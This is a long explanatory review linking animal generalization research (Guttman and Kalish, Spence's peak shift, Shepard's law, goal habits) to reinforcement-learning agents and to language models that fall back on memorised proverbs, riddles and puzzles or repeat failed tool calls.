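Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published the classic example in 1956. They rewarded pigeons for pecking a disc lit by a single colour, such as 550-nanometre green light. They then stopped the food and varied the disc's colour. The birds pecked most at the trained colour, and their pecking declined smoothly and roughly symmetrically as the wavelength moved away from it in either direction.

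Earlier researchers had averaged results across groups, so a smooth curve could have come from animals that each responded fully or not at all. Collins notes in *Generalization and Decision Theory* that Guttman and Kalish answered this criticism with gradients from single birds. The gradients also kept their shape through long testing, which counts against Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade's suggestion that the testing itself might help create them.

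Lashley and Wade also argued that animals respond to new stimuli because they haven't yet learned to tell them apart from the trained one. *Attention & Categorization*, a university textbook chapter, describes evidence for and against this. Pigeons that had earned food only during a 1,000 Hz tone later pecked equally often at every pitch from 300 to 3,500 Hz. Pecking peaked sharply in other pigeons that had also learned that a 950 Hz tone meant no food. But birds raised in light of a single wavelength still pecked more at colours close to it, so some gradients don't depend on experience of different stimuli.

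Practice usually makes gradients steeper. In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck at a disc with a vertical line. After two sessions, they pecked about 50% more at a vertical line than at a horizontal one, and after 14 sessions, they pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line as at the horizontal one.

### Shepard's law

In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that all gradients have the same form if we measure distance by how different two stimuli seem to the animal:

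g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here g is the strength of the response relative to the response to the trained stimulus, d is the psychological distance from that stimulus, and k sets how fast the response fades with distance. If the response halves over the first unit of distance, it falls to a quarter after two units and an eighth after three. Psychological distance can differ from physical distance. For example, people find two notes an octave apart more alike than many notes that are closer in frequency.

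Shepard derived the law from a problem of inference. An animal that has eaten one good berry doesn't know how wide the range of good berries is. The more a second berry differs from the first, the fewer of the possible ranges include both. Averaging over those ranges gives the probability that the second berry is good, which falls roughly exponentially as the difference grows.

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found that bell-shaped Gaussian curves usually fit the data better than exponential ones. They made an exception for stimuli that vary in intensity, such as brightness or loudness, because animals often respond more as intensity rises, even beyond the trained level.

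### Peak shift

In 1959, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550 nm light but not at a second colour. When the second colour was 590 nm, the birds later pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour that had never earned them food. Groups trained with unrewarded colours closer to 550 nm showed the same effect. Hanson called it peak shift, because the strongest response moves past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one.

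In 1937, Hull's colleague Spence had published a theory that predicts this. He proposed that rewarded responses to one stimulus build up excitation and unrewarded responses to the other build up inhibition. Both spread to similar stimuli, and the animal's response to any stimulus depends on excitation minus inhibition.

Suppose that excitation has a height of 1 at 550 nm, inhibition has a height of 0.6 at 560 nm, and both are Gaussian curves with a standard deviation of 15 nm. The strength of the response at wavelength x is then:

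R(x) = exp(−(x − 550)² / 450) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 560)² / 450)

| Wavelength | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 540 nm | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 544 nm | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 550 nm | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 560 nm | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 570 nm | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.07 |

The response peaks near 544 nm. Excitation is almost flat around its own peak, so it falls by only 0.08 from 550 to 544 nm. Inhibition is steeper over that range and falls by 0.14.

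This result depends on the shape of the curves. If both followed Shepard's exponential law with the same k, the peak would stay at 550 nm. On the far side of the rewarded colour, excitation and inhibition would fall by the same proportion with each step, so the difference between them would shrink. Peak shift therefore fits better with the rounded curves that Ghirlanda and Enquist favour, although perceptual noise could also round an exponential peak.

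Other experiments support the role of inhibition. Herbert Terrace trained pigeons with an unrewarded stimulus that was at first too faint to attract pecks, and strengthened it so gradually that the birds never pecked it. They had no unrewarded responses to build inhibition, and Terrace found no peak shift. However, *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes peak shift as a result of this procedure. Pigeons that learned a discrimination while on a tranquilliser did peck the unrewarded stimulus but showed no peak shift, possibly because the drug made going unrewarded less unpleasant.

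Spence's theory also predicts that unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one cancel each other's effects. *When time matters* cites an experiment on people that used this design and found no shift.

The theory fits the size of the effects less well. With the curves in the example, an unrewarded colour at 590 nm would move the peak by about 0.6 nm, whereas the peak for Hanson's pigeons moved by about 10 nm. Curves twice as wide would give a shift of about 8 nm, so the prediction depends heavily on the curves' widths, which must be measured separately. Collins also reports that when researchers combined measured gradients, the largest drop in responding came at the rewarded stimulus instead of the unrewarded one. Pigeons also often peck faster at the rewarded colour once another colour is no longer rewarded, which subtracting inhibition can't explain.

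Collins questions whether a gradient shows a response getting weaker. In an earlier experiment, rats had to press a key at once after fast clicks but wait at least six seconds after slow ones. At intermediate click rates, their average delay was also intermediate, but nearly all the individual delays were either one to two seconds or six to seven. The rats were mixing two learned responses, and averaging made the mixture look like a gradient.

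Collins's analysis of the timing of pigeons' pecks gave similar results. A shifted peak appeared when pigeons pecked in the usual rewarded pattern more often at a neighbouring colour than at the rewarded one. A trained policy that outputs action probabilities could likewise perform a learned action at full strength but less often as the situation changes.

### Learning a relation instead

Wolfgang Köhler trained birds and chimpanzees to choose the brighter of two lights. When he then offered them the rewarded light and an even brighter one, they chose the new light. Köhler concluded that they had learned a relation, "choose the brighter", rather than a response to a particular light. Spence could explain the same choice as peak shift, because the new light is further in brightness from the unrewarded one.

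The two accounts differ in their predictions for stimuli far outside the training range. According to Spence, the response should fade once a light is very unlike the rewarded one. An animal that follows the relation between the lights should keep choosing the brighter one, and may do so more reliably as the difference in brightness becomes more obvious.

People usually follow the relation when they can find one. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) taught students to tell apart two artists' pictures of nine coloured circles. One artist's circles might, for example, be slightly bluer and larger. The researchers told each student to attend to either colour or size, then tested them on more extreme pictures. The attended feature distinguished the artists in every test picture for one group, but in only half of them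 for the other.

Among the 184 students in the analysis, those who could always use their rule became more accurate as the pictures became more extreme. They also rated the extreme pictures as less typical of the artist, so they were not simply mistaking these for the training pictures. The other group's accuracy rose at first and then seemed to fall, as in peak shift, but the evidence for the fall was weak (p = 0.037, against a corrected threshold of 0.033). Lee and Livesey conclude that people learn about both the features and the relation, and rely on similarity instead when the relation stops being useful.

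### What maze agents prefer

Pigeons have one history of training with each colour, whereas developers often train an AI system on one objective after another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training on successive objectives affects an agent's response to new objects. They used 8 × 8 mazes in which the goal was an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

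Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which gave another 96. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. A further 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least some of their mazes.

The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They combined four colours and six shapes into 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes with each pair. Green and two of the shapes had never been part of a goal.

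Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two such objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although consistency alone doesn't show how dangerous an agent would be.

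Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Black had the least influence of any colour, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Earlier research had found that image-processing networks of this kind tend to classify objects by shape, so agents with other kinds of network may generalise differently.

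Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had earned reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

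### Training as projection

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model of how training changes an agent's values. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises those weights until the goal's value reaches a target. If every feature is equally easy to learn, the rule is:

w ← w + φ · (T − φ · w) / (φ · φ)

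The list w holds the feature weights, and T is the target value. The list φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The term φ · w is the goal's current value, and φ · φ is its number of features, two. Each stage therefore splits the remaining gap equally between the goal's colour and shape.

Many combinations of weights would give the goal its target value, and training moves the agent's weights to the nearest one, which is a projection in geometric terms. Training leaves the weights on features the goal lacks unchanged, because changing them would not make the goal more valuable.

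Suppose that all weights start at 0 and the target is 1. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a blue cross:

| | Red | Cross | Blue | Value of red cross | Value of blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After the blue cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

At the start of the second stage, the blue cross is already worth 0.5 because of its shape. Training adds 0.25 each to blue and cross to bring the total to 1.0. The extra value for crosses also raises the red cross to 1.25. The agent now chooses its old goal over its new one with a probability of about 0.56, even though all its recent reward came from the new one. If the second goal had been a blue ring, the two goals would have shared no features and tied at 1.0.

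Blue also ends up with half the weight it would have had if the agent had trained only on the blue cross. Psychologists call the equivalent effect in animals blocking, because prior learning about one cue blocks learning about another. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1972 theory of conditioning that predicts blocking. In both models, learning depends on the gap between a target and the combined value of all the features present.

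In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young's fitted strengths are 8.9 for cross, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. If we use these strengths in the example and ignore effects between features, the red cross still ranks higher, at 1.22 to 1.0.

The model used 57 fitted parameters, shared across all 298 agents, to predict the preferred object from training history alone. It was correct in 87.71% of clear cases, and in 79.03% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77.28% of clear cases, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. But a version that left out the order of the stages was correct in 87.10%. Order makes a clear difference when two goals share a feature, but explains little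 of the variation overall.

The model also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When it was fitted only to agents with one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents with two goals better than the alternatives did. But Brown and Young used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent from a single random starting point.

### Do networks show peak shift?

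There is little direct evidence of peak shift in deep networks. The agent in the example prefers an old goal because of value left over from earlier training, whereas peak shift comes from learning to avoid something. The two look similar because the agent's favourite object is not the one that most recently earned reward.

Brown and Young's model includes something like Spence's inhibition. When a distractor is present, training lowers the value of the distractor's features in proportion to how likely the agent is to choose it. But the experiments could not test for peak shift, because crosses and rings don't lie on a scale as wavelengths do.

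*Categorical Perception* (2020) describes a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits and then processed a series of images that changed gradually from a 4 into a 9. Before training, each step along the series changed the network's internal activity by about the same amount. After training, the steps near the boundary between 4 and 9 changed it most. This shows that the network had become best at telling apart images near the boundary, but it doesn't show which image the network treated as the best example of a 4.

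To test for peak shift, researchers could reward an agent for approaching one shade and not a neighbouring one, then offer it a wide range of shades. They could run a similar test on a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers to guide its training. For example, if people had preferred answers of 200 words to answers of 250, the researchers could check whether the reward model gave its highest score to answers shorter than 200 words.

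A score that kept rising as answers got shorter would not prove that the reward model had learned the relation "shorter is better". A network that multiplies length by a negative weight would give the same result without comparing any answers. Lee and Livesey mention a similar difficulty with people, whose generalization gradients, if very broad, can look like a rule unless the test includes extreme enough stimuli.

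### Similarity or an inferred goal

A trained response can reach a new object because the object resembles a trained one, or because the agent has worked out what its training was for. After training on red crosses, these explanations predict different behaviour:

| New object | Spread by similarity | Agent infers that crosses are the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Red ring | Some pursuit, because of the colour | No pursuit |
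| Green cross | Less pursuit than of a red cross | As much pursuit as of a red cross |
| Green ring | Little or no pursuit | No pursuit |
| Red cross, after learning separately that red rings earn nothing | Less pursuit, because red has lost value | As much pursuit as before |

Most of what Brown and Young found looks like generalisation by similarity. They could predict choices by giving each object a score that added a value for its colour to a value for its shape. This achieved about 88% of the improvement over random guessing that came from scoring every object separately. If an agent had learned to pursue crosses as its goal, redness would not have affected its choices.

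Graded behaviour doesn't rule out inference, though. An agent that was unsure whether its goal was red things or crosses might also pursue a red ring some of the time, and Shepard derived a smooth gradient from such uncertainty. Seeing how the agent responds to new evidence separates the explanations better than a single test does. Learning that red rings earn nothing should make an agent that is inferring its goal more confident that the goal is crosses, whereas if the response spreads by similarity, the same experience should make the agent less keen on red crosses too.

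Developers should expect different behaviour out of distribution depending on whether a policy generalises by similarity or pursues an inferred goal. If behaviour spreads by similarity, it should weaken or become a mixture of responses as situations grow less familiar. The situations it spreads to should depend on which features were easiest to learn, and behaviour from earlier training may return when a feature of that training reappears. An agent with an inferred goal could pursue it at full strength in situations that look nothing like its training. That would be useful if the goal were right, but a mistaken goal could also persist much further from training than behaviour that spreads by similarity.

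Neither pattern shows whether the behaviour is a habit. An agent that pursues crosses of every colour could keep doing so after learning that crosses had become worthless, while an agent that pursues only objects very similar to a red cross might stop as soon as it learned this.

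## Learned priors that override instructions in language models

If trained responses generalise by similarity, they should be strongest in situations that almost match the training, even when a small difference changes the right response. Language models often face such cases because famous sayings, riddles and puzzles appear many times in their training text. When a user changes one word of a saying, nearly everything else in the context still points to the usual ending. The model's prior, its tendency to continue text in the way most common in training, may then override an explicit instruction.

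### A proverb in log-odds

Suppose a user asks a model for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The familiar ending is "fonder". We can compare the two endings by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A simple model treats the log-odds as the sum of two opposing terms:

log [P(heavy) / P(fonder)] = prior + instruction

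The prior term is the log-odds without the instruction, and the instruction term is how far the instruction shifts them. If "fonder" is normally 1,000 times as likely as "heavy", the prior term for "heavy" is −6.9. An instruction term of +5 multiplies the odds of "heavy" by about 150, but the sum is still −1.9. If these are the only two possible words, the model writes "heavy" with a probability of 0.13.

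| Hypothetical model | Usual odds of "fonder" | Prior | Instruction | Sum | Probability of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 to 1 | −3.9 | +5 | +1.1 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 | −6.9 | +5 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Large | 10,000 to 1 | −9.2 | +11 | +1.8 | 0.86 |

The medium model does worse than the small one because it has learned the proverb more strongly but is no better at following the instruction. The large model has learned the proverb most strongly, but the instruction affects it enough to override the proverb.

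In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), Han-yu Wang measured this kind of conflict by redefining words. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer was "forest", but the familiar one was "hospital". A control prompt gave the same definition to "class", a word with weaker associations. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the log-odds of "forest" over "hospital" were 16.78 for "class" and 8.03 for "doctor". The familiar meaning of "doctor" roughly halved the log-odds, but the model still strongly favored "forest".

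A word's familiar meaning interfered with its new definition, on average, in all 11 models Wang tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Interference was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It was greater when the model had a stronger prior, except when the prompt redefined a word as its opposite. But each extra unit of prior predicted only about 0.1 units more interference. If the effects of the prior and the definition simply added up, we would expect a figure much closer to 1. An explicit definition therefore seems to weaken the familiar association as well as compete with it.

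### The strong-prior tasks

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report the results of a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They attribute some of the winning entries to a strong prior. Three of these set memorised text or meanings against an instruction:

- **Resisting Correction** asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes, such as "prios" for "priors".
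- **Memo Trap** asks for an altered quotation, as in the proverb example.
- **Redefine** gives a symbol a new meaning. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit.

Each test measured which of two continuations the model gave a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. People agreed with the intended answer on every example they checked.

On Memo Trap, larger models were less accurate in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest. Training models to follow instructions sometimes made them do worse on Resisting Correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

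*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gives scores for Google's PaLM models, which show that the trend can reverse:

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before answering, on the same tasks. More reasoning improved all three on Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap it helped o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when it began to use extended reasoning. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed about the same.

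So the decline in the original contest was not a lasting effect of making models more capable. Some of the improvement could come from exposure to the tasks, because the data had been public since 2023. A model can also score well while some conflict remains. The model in the "doctor" example would have scored full marks despite losing half of its margin.

### Altered riddles and puzzles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles while keeping most of the wording. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation.

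Nine models answered each riddle ten times without extended reasoning. They were right on 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the originals. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always treated it as a trick question.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The results for five of the models were:

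| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if exposure strengthens a response that the wording then triggers. But a strong memory evidently doesn't have to control the answer, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered the same number of riddles, and only Gemini usually noticed when the trick had been removed.

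Looking for a trick can also be a reasonable response to what the speaker probably wants, because questions in this style usually have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. They prompted the models for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for checking.

Other collections of altered puzzles are harder to interpret because models' high failure rates are partly a result of how people selected the puzzles. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles until the solution was trivial, and kept editing if large models did not mistakenly give the original solution.

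*GIM* (2026) includes a version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with an added weight limit and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.796 out of 1 on it at their highest reasoning settings. This suggests that current models can often handle a changed puzzle with extended reasoning, but the evidence is a single problem scored with partial credit.

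### Reasoning back to the familiar problem

Extended reasoning sometimes leads a model to solve the familiar version of a problem instead of the one in the prompt. In the usual Fibonacci puzzle, a pair of rabbits multiplies month after month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never changes. A model answered this correctly without extended reasoning, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual sequence. In another case, the prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs, and the model treated this statement as a typing error.

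Their test set contains 80 altered puzzles based on ten ideas, plus 84 altered mathematics problems, 34 of them from AIME, a competition for school students. To separate misreading from reverting, they calculated accuracy only for responses that seemed to take in the changed condition. The table gives these scores without and then with extended reasoning:

| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME problems |
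|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2%, 38.5% | 46.2%, 24.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3%, 38.3% | 45.1%, 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.2%, 51.7% | 54.7%, 49.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0%, 65.9% | 57.8%, 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1%, 69.4% | 58.6%, 50.5% |

Jang and colleagues also checked whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. When reasoning models gave wrong answers, their reasoning became more like the original solution as it went on. The models' own text may have made the familiar solution more likely with each step.

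The puzzle results are more convincing than the mathematics results, because the mathematics answer key contains errors. One sample problem asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key lists both 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would have lost the mark. The measure of whether a model understood the change is also indirect, because it relies on another language model's judgment of whether the first 15 paragraphs contained something similar to the correct solution.

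A model that treats a change to a famous puzzle as a typing error may be making a sensible inference, since most near-copies of such puzzles probably are misquotations. To test for this, the researchers added hints, such as telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors and that it must follow the instructions. The best hint raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33.3% to 45.3%. Assuming an error may explain some of the failures, but the model still fell back on the familiar solution after being told that the problem was correct.

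Making a model reason less does not reliably fix the problem. Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. With more reasoning effort, o4-mini did better on the altered problems. The models Jang and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones.

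### Repeating a failed tool call

A response can also gain strength within a single context. When an AI agent calls a tool, such as a calendar or a file editor, its software usually adds the call and the result to the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that they were more likely to repeat a failed call when the context included the error message, even though the message should discourage another attempt.

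Gumaan compared how likely each model was to write a faulty call before and after a record of the call's failure was added to the context. When the models had four possible calls to choose from, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When they always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the record was added.

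To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Being told that the call had failed made repetition only slightly more likely in simulated office tasks, and slightly less likely in a program-repair task.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability of repeating one about the same. Replacing the text of the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the call's effect on repetition. A second recorded failure of the same call made repetition even more likely, and a third increased the probability a little more.

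This resembles the repetition rule for habits, in which each repetition strengthens the habit by less than the last, regardless of reward. But here the increase comes from text in the context, and the weights do not change. The models had not made the faulty calls themselves. Gumaan created them by altering correct calls and inserted them into the record. Copying text is enough to explain the result, without any learning from the model's own behaviour.

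In a further experiment, a model with 500 million parameters chose its own actions on 24 tasks. It always picked the likeliest next token.

| What happened after a failed call | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|
| Software kept the call and the error message | 31% |
| Software also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% |
| Software replaced the call with a description | 16% |
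| Software blocked the exact text of the call | 8% |
| Software deleted the failed attempt | 80% |

Deleting the failure restored the context that had produced the faulty call, so the model usually produced it again. This resembles a habit more than copying does, because the same situation triggers the same action without a record of the earlier action. However, any fixed policy that always picks its most likely action will do this, even one that plans. Blocking the text stopped most of the repetition but did not help the model complete more tasks.

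The effect weakened with model size within each family, and Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Loops also complicate tests of larger models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, considered treating how often a model measured a block as a sign of its commitment to estimating the height well. They cautioned that a model can get stuck repeating an output, so frequent measuring could reflect either habit or deliberate effort.

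### Habit or Stroop interference

Familiar riddles and puzzles trigger old answers much as a familiar chamber triggers lever pressing. The link with memorisation suggests that these responses strengthen with exposure, as habits often do. Some models also state the changed condition correctly but then solve the usual version of the problem, much like the professor at the closed entrance or the agent that named the safe but used a drawer.

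However, these tests can't establish a habit in the technical sense, because the models never experienced an outcome that later lost its value. Most of them learned the familiar text by predicting the next word, and "fonder" was never a means of getting anything. The user has changed which answer is correct, but hasn't devalued a result that the answer used to produce.

Reasoning often removes the effect easily. This also seems to count against habit, but it is weaker evidence, because people can often override habits too when they have enough time to answer. Cases where reasoning restores the familiar problem are harder to explain as habit, because the extra time makes the answer worse.

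The Stroop effect is a closer comparison. It appears when people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in green ink. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites the original figures, in which naming 100 such colours took 110.3 seconds, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain squares. The ink colours did not slow people down when they read the words instead. Children who can't yet read show little interference, and the interference grows as reading becomes automatic.

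The Stroop effect requires only a practised response that conflicts with an instruction. It can occur without anyone devaluing an outcome, and even when the person knows exactly what to do throughout. The effect matches the proverb example well. It also explains why interference varies in degree and can persist when the final answer is correct, as it did with the redefined words.

Language models show the effect in the Stroop task itself. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models a text version that asked for a colour label and told them to ignore a colour word. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the label and word agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted. For people doing the original task, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the distracting word in 37.6% of the conflicting cases, compared with 4.2% for people.

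*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found similar interference with pictures of coloured words, although its size depended on how precisely the prompt specified the task. The main prompt asked what colour the word was, which could mean the ink colour or the colour the word names. Some of the apparent interference may therefore have come from the question's ambiguity.

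The comparison also has limits. The conflict mostly slows people down, whereas in these tests it caused errors or changed probabilities in the models. Wang borrows the design of the Stroop task but does not assume that models and people share a mechanism.

Stroop interference and habit can also occur together, since a stimulus-response association could produce both. Testing for habit requires changing the value of an outcome, whereas testing for Stroop interference requires asking for a response that conflicts with the learned one. Everitt and colleagues list the Stroop test among measures of people's ability to inhibit a response, and treat devaluation as a separate kind of test. To separate the two in a language model, researchers could train it to earn points by completing proverbs, then make the points worthless and allow it to stop. If it stopped at once but still struggled, when asked,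 to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder", it would show Stroop-like interference without a habit.

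## Goals chosen by habit and pursued by planning

The habits described so far link a situation to a response, such as pressing a lever or finishing a proverb. A situation may also trigger a goal, which a person or machine then pursues by planning. Such behaviour is flexible in how it reaches the goal but insensitive to whether the goal is still worth reaching.

Suppose a woman's firm moved across town last week, after she had driven to the old office for ten years. On Monday, while thinking about a meeting, she sets off for the old office. The police have closed her usual bridge. She estimates that another bridge would take 35 minutes and the tunnel 28, so she takes the tunnel for the first time and arrives at an empty building. She chose the route by predicting how long each option would take, but she headed for the old office out of habit, without considering what she would gain there,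 even though she knew the new address.

The professor who heads for a closed entrance makes a different mistake. In Wood and colleagues' account, he turns toward an open doorway once he notices that the entrance is closed. Getting to his office is still worthwhile, and only his habitual route has failed.

### Stored values for goals

A planner can compare ways of reaching a goal, but it needs a goal first. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) point out that a person could pursue a vast number of goals at any moment and can't evaluate them all. They suggest that people store a value for each goal, based on how rewarding it has been in similar situations. A journalist, for example, can treat getting interviews as a good goal every day. But interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident,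 so the journalist still has to plan.

The stored value can follow the same rule as a cached action value, except that it belongs to a goal g:

V(g) ← V(g) + α(r − V(g))

Suppose the old office has a stored value of 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and two rewarding trips have given the new office a value of 0.19. If a trip to the empty building gives a reward of 0, the old office's value would fall below the new one's only after 15 wasted trips. Real drivers learn much faster, so people must have some way of overruling stored values.

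A person can also plan by predicting the next few situations and adding a stored value for everything after them. Kool and colleagues describe experiments on this "plan-until-habit" strategy. In a three-step task, people seemed to plan as far as the second step and rely on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they seemed to rely on stored values for the second step too. The driver could be doing something similar if she plans her route but relies on an old estimate of what arriving is worth.

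### The experiment by Cushman and Morris

Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested the idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), using modified versions of the two-step task. Kool and colleagues describe one version with four actions, two of which were available on each trial. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue situation, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Every action also had the same low probability of leading to a green situation instead. Any of the three situations could lead to a reward.

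In the critical trials, someone chose action 1, presumably aiming for blue, but landed in green and received a reward. The researchers then looked at what the person did when action 3 was available. Action 3 also leads to blue, but the person had not just taken it.

| How the person chooses | Effect of the green reward on action 1 | Effect on action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values of actions | More likely | None |
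| Planning from what each action leads to | None | None |
| Stored values of goals, then planning | More likely | More likely |

A model-free learner credits the action it took, so the reward has no effect on action 3. A model-based planner learns that green is rewarding, but every action is equally likely to lead there, so this doesn't affect its choice. If people instead credit the goal they were pursuing, the value of blue rises even though they never reached it. They then plan how to get to blue and choose action 3.

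As an invented example, suppose blue and red both start with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. A green reward of 1 raises blue's value to 0.6. If the odds of choosing blue over red are e^(5 × difference in value), the probability of choosing action 3 over an action that leads to red rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

Across several experiments, people showed the predicted effect on action 3, which they had not taken. Stored action values and planning both predict no effect on that action, so neither one, nor a mixture of the two, can explain the result.

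### Objections and a later test

One objection to many two-step experiments is that people may plan whole sequences of actions and then carry them out automatically. This can look like model-free learning, because a reward at the end makes a person repeat the whole sequence. Morris and Cushman (2019) examined this alternative in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, and Melnikoff and colleagues report that both model-free learning and action sequences contributed to people's choices. Repeating a sequence doesn't easily explain the 2015 result, though, since the reward affected an action outside the rewarded sequence.

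Generalisation is harder to rule out. People may treat actions 1 and 3 as similar because both lead to blue, so rewarding one makes them more likely to choose the other, even if they never select blue as a goal. The experiment also didn't make blue worthless to see whether people would keep pursuing it. It is good evidence that past reward influences which goals people choose, but weaker evidence that goals can become habits in the technical sense.

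In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) looked for the inflexibility that a habit should produce. Their 86 participants viewed fields of moving, coloured shapes and judged colour, shape or direction of motion, depending on a cue. Correct answers had an 85% chance of reward under one of these three rules and a 15% chance under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants continued the task without rewards.

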